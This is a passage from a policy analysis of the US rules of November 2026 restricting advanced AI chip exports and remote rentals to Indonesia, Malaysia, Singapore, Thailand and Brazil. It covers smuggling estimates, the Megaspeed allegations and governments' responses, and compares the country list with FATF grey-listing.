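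The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips had reached China in the previous three months. If each chip cost $40,000 to $60,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy roughly 17,000 to 25,000 chips. At the same pace, that is roughly 70,000 to 100,000 chips a year, which is below the think tank's central estimate but well within its range.

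Trade figures are a poor guide to chip diversion. Nvidia counts sales by where it sends the bill, and many multinational companies pay their bills in Singapore. That country of six million people accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, but Nvidia shipped less than 2% of its sales there.

The US government has licensed about six times as many chips for export to China as the central estimate of the number smuggled there in 2024, although few of the licensed chips had arrived by August 2026. Malaysian officials might reasonably question why smuggled chips are such a serious threat when the US has licensed so many more.

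### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally. BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. In May 2025 BIS warned that an operator might need a licence if it knew a customer was training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training stayed outside the controls.

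Some of the rentals were large. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had trained a model on about 300 rented servers in Malaysia, or about 2,400 chips if each server held eight. It also described a data centre in Jakarta where an Indonesian telecoms company had installed about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for its customer, a Shanghai developer.

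BIS now seems to take a stricter view of whether earlier projects of this kind were legal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the new rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" on this question. The answer probably depends on who the chips were for. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains that exporters already needed a licence to send chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient had its headquarters or parent company in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre for a single Chinese customer, BIS can argue that the customer is the real recipient, while the company can cite the advice of 2009 and 2014.

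The operators have the better case on ordinary rentals. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests most members thought the law did not already cover it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia chips, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of the chips to Chinese companies through subsidiaries in the region, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. At the rough prices used earlier, that would be 125,000 to 190,000 chips, about as many as the central estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

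The suspicions dated back to at least October 2025, when The New York Times reported that American officials were investigating the company. Singapore's police said they were looking into it too. Nvidia said at the time that it had made its own inquiries and found no reason to think that anyone was diverting the chips.

Megaspeed could have legally rented chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers on a huge scale, but it needed a licence to ship the same chips to Shenzhen. Investigators therefore have to find out where the hardware is. Ang reports that Indonesian officials raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found unused server racks with no graphics chips in them, which suggests that nobody ever installed the chips there but doesn't show where they went.

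BIS issued its new rule in November 2026.

### Malaysia's permits and Singapore's prosecutions

Malaysia and Singapore had acted against diversion long before the rule. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington had asked his country to track every shipment of advanced Nvidia chips entering the country. On 4 July Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting curbs on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Ten days later, Malaysia began to require a permit and at least 30 days' notice to export American AI chips or move them through the country.

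The trade ministry could act this quickly because a 2010 law on strategic goods let it do so without a vote in parliament. The timing resembles the FATF cases in which a government changed its law soon after being threatened with a worse listing. The permit rule also helped Malaysia's reputation while disrupting little trade, since a smuggler who was already lying to Nvidia was unlikely to apply for a permit.

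The United States did not issue the curbs it was drafting. The permit rule may have helped prevent them, but the United States was also working towards a trade truce with China that year, which gave it another reason to hold back.

In February 2025, Singapore police and customs officers raided 22 places and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The men had allegedly lied to the server makers Dell and Supermicro about who would end up with the equipment. The case involved about $390 million worth of servers, which a minister said had gone on to Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips.

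Prosecutors charged fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. A dealer who told Dell the truth about a Chinese buyer might have broken American law but not Singapore's. It is unclear how much the threat of curbs influenced the case. The minister said it began with an anonymous tip, although American officials were asking at the time whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had got chips through Singapore.

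These steps did not keep either country off the list. Governments that want to know whether early reform helps can now look at Malaysia, which introduced its permits 16 months before the United States listed it. The United States might have listed Malaysia sooner without the permits, but nobody outside the US government can know that.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, as an executive order now requires, and states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

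The timing gives reason to doubt the motive. President Trump was leaving for China, where he was due to meet Xi Jinping on the day the rule took effect, and he often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. The Commerce Department was also under pressure after reports that it had ignored smuggling, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. The five countries may still have been the right ones to list, but their governments could easily conclude that they were caught up in a quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

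The first part of the rule covers rentals and applies everywhere in the world. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or Country Group D:5. In H100s, the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 760 chips.

Morrison Foerster notes that data centres count together if a network lets them share work as one system. An operator that bought its chips to serve other customers also needs a licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. BIS will judge applications case by case.

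The limit is low. At 40% of full speed, 760 H100s do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. They would need more than ten years to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. The limit is close to the 1,000 chips at which Trager and colleagues proposed that countries license a data centre. Both rentals that The Wall Street Journal described would have been well above the limit.

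An exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can train a language model, so somebody has to check what the customer is running. American inspectors had the same problem with exported computers in the 1990s.

The second part, the country list, now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. Exporters that file monthly reports don't need one if the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to its data centres in Malaysia, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence.

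This exemption makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more or can punish them more easily. It also gives American companies a commercial advantage, as an FAA downgrade does for American airlines, so Southeast Asian governments have some reason to suspect the motive.

Listing also hurts companies that design chips, though less obviously. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that a design is a restricted AI chip unless they can show that it isn't, and they have fewer ways to show this when the designer is in a country that now needs a licence. Malaysia wants to design its own advanced chips, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the British company Arm $250 million over ten years for chip designs and training. Being on the list could make that goal harder to reach.

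The commerce secretary can add more countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens countries that "tolerate evasion" with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It could put companies involved in evasion on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American exporters can't supply without a licence.

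BIS gives only security purposes for the rule, such as keeping advanced AI away from weapons programmes and cyber-espionage. It did not present the country list as a way to get governments to test or regulate AI models. When BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, it also removed that rule's controls on model weights, which had at least some indirect value for safety.

### Tiers again

The Trump administration had rejected Biden's tiers as too complex. With its own rule in force, countries again fall into groups with different terms:

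| Destination | Licence for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including Japan, Poland and India | Not required for the destination alone |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, unless the buyer is US-owned |
| Country Groups D:1 and D:4, including much of Central Asia and the Middle East | Required |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Required, on the strictest terms |

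The November rule restores the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the Diffusion Rule had replaced with a worldwide one. A buyer whose parent company is in China needs a licence wherever the buyer is located. Separate BIS rules from earlier in 2026 cover the UAE's exemptions and H200 sales to China.

Poland and Malaysia were both in the middle tier in January 2025. Poland has since risen to the group that needs no licence, without having to complete any reform, while Malaysia fell despite introducing a permit system. This may fairly reflect the risk, because the suspected diversion was happening in Southeast Asia. But it means a country's position depended more on where smugglers and Chinese customers went than on what its government did.

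Brazil's listing is the hardest of the five to explain, because the Megaspeed allegations concern Southeast Asia. One guess is that Brazil was included because TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, announced a very large data centre in the north-east of the country in December 2025. However, much of TikTok's computing might qualify for the recommender exemption anyway.

### Compared with a grey list

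The licence list resembles FATF's grey list in naming countries where something forbidden passes through too easily. It gives their governments much less to work with:

| | FATF grey list | Licence list of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published thresholds for laws and results | A "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" |
| Hearing | Comments on two drafts, meetings with assessors and a statement to the plenary | Public comments until 19 January 2027, after the rule took effect |
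| Action plan | A list of tasks agreed with the government | A warning not to tolerate evasion |
| Review dates | Three times a year | A licence deadline for data centres, 17 February 2027 |
| Way off | A visit, then a decision by consensus | BIS would have to amend its regulations |

The criterion is vague because the Bureau of Industry and Security calls the risk "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another, which are different tests. A country can have more diversion than average because it has more chips, as Malaysia does, and still have decent controls. Malaysia's officials have no public report on their failings comparable to Monaco's evaluation.

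FATF's long hearings have a drawback. If BIS had given Malaysia the two years' warning that Monaco got, dealers could have shipped all the chips they wanted before the licence requirement began. A government that controls a fast-moving product therefore has good reason to list a country before hearing its case, but it then needs to hear that case quickly.

How a country gets off the licence list matters more. BIS can amend its regulations at any time, as it did for the UAE, so this list could be easier to leave than FATF's. But Indonesia can't treat what the UAE offered as a checklist for getting off the list.

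The five governments therefore know that they should stop diversion, but not how much they would have to stop, or by when, for BIS to remove them from the list. The threat against countries that "tolerate evasion" makes this worse, because it is much harder for a government to show that it didn't tolerate smuggling that was hidden from it than to show that it has passed a law or hired inspectors.

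### Banks moved first

Lenders reacted before any list existed. On 13 November, when new American controls were only a possibility, banking executives said that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

This is close to the market enforcement that Morse describes. No government had told the banks to stop lending, but they worried that a data centre might end up without chips or without Chinese tenants to pay for them. A developer who can't borrow will complain to ministers. The harm also reaches people with influence. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that companies have invested nearly $100 billion in Malaysian data centres since 2021. Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that data centres and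 cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026 alone.

The figure of one half comes from bankers who spoke to a newspaper, and the paused loans could still resume. Grey-listing has had only modest effects, which is another reason for caution. But serious harm is more plausible here, because a half-built data centre is worth very little if nobody can get chips for it, whereas banks can still send money to a grey-listed country.

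Mustaffa says the projects most at risk are those that depend on demand from Chinese companies. That limits the damage to Malaysia as a whole, because American companies can keep building. It may also limit the pressure for reform, since the biggest and best-connected investors are exempt.

### What the governments did

Singapore's response was the quickest and most practical. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) reports that within a day, two ministries issued a joint statement saying that Singapore did not "condone" companies that used it to break other countries' laws. The ministries were already discussing with American officials how to give Singapore companies "trusted access" to chips. *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (Stan, 2026) reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the police investigation into Megaspeed was continuing. By 18 November the two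 countries had agreed to follow up on arrangements for such access to chips, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

Singapore is bargaining more than reforming or protesting. It offered to cooperate in an investigation it was already running and asked for terms for its companies in return. If it succeeds, trusted companies may get their chips while the country stays on the list, which is roughly how the UAE's exemptions work. The other four governments could then copy the arrangement, provided that somebody publishes the conditions.

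Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for sending chips to China and would examine data centres more closely, Ang reports. Checking who is using a data centre takes trained staff, as did fixing Thailand's aviation regulator, which took the country much longer than passing a law for FATF.

Indonesia was mostly waiting, saying it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how the rule would affect their operations and investment. Its raid on Megaspeed's subsidiary was real enforcement, but it came before the listing and at American request, so the listing did not cause it. Brazil's position is the least clear of the five.

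On 13 November, before the rule was announced, Malaysia's trade ministry said that it was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from the country and, if so, whether they had done it legally. On 18 November, two days after the announcement that listed Malaysia, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the American rules. He also wanted Washington to explain what the rules required of operators that served third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). His ministry was still waiting for official word from the United States and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects once it arrived, Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports.

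Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, made the clearest protest. On 1 December he accepted the rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His tone was mild, and he pointed out that American companies are important investors in Malaysia's chip industry. If BIS refuses a licence for Nvidia chips bound for a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, he can't stop it. He can decline to help enforce the refusal, although that might count as tolerating evasion.

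The same day, Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips. He said the authorities lacked proper records of who was buying them and were struggling to enforce the rules (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026).

This admission means that for 16 months under the permit rule of July 2025, Malaysia required notice from anyone sending American AI chips out of the country without knowing who was bringing them in. The rule may have been partly ceremonial, but Malaysia may also have been trying to police a trade it couldn't see. If Washington supplies the importers' names, Malaysia's response will test whether it meant to enforce the rule. BIS already receives some of this information through export filings, and it will get much more from licence applications and monthly reports.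 The United States could share it with little difficulty, apart from objections from exporters who want to keep their customers secret.

The list has caused less anger than the Diffusion Rule did in Europe, although the accusation is worse. One likely reason is that Malaysia and Singapore have open investigations into missing chips, and both depend heavily on American companies. Their polite response doesn't mean they accept the list as fair.

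On 6 December, less than three weeks after the rule took effect, Anwar called the matter "quite worrying" but under control for now, and assigned two ministers to assess the impact, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). Existing data centres can keep serving large Chinese customers without licences until 17 February. By then Malaysia will need to know which of its 117 projects have such customers, and whether it does will be a better sign of reform than anything its ministers have said so far.
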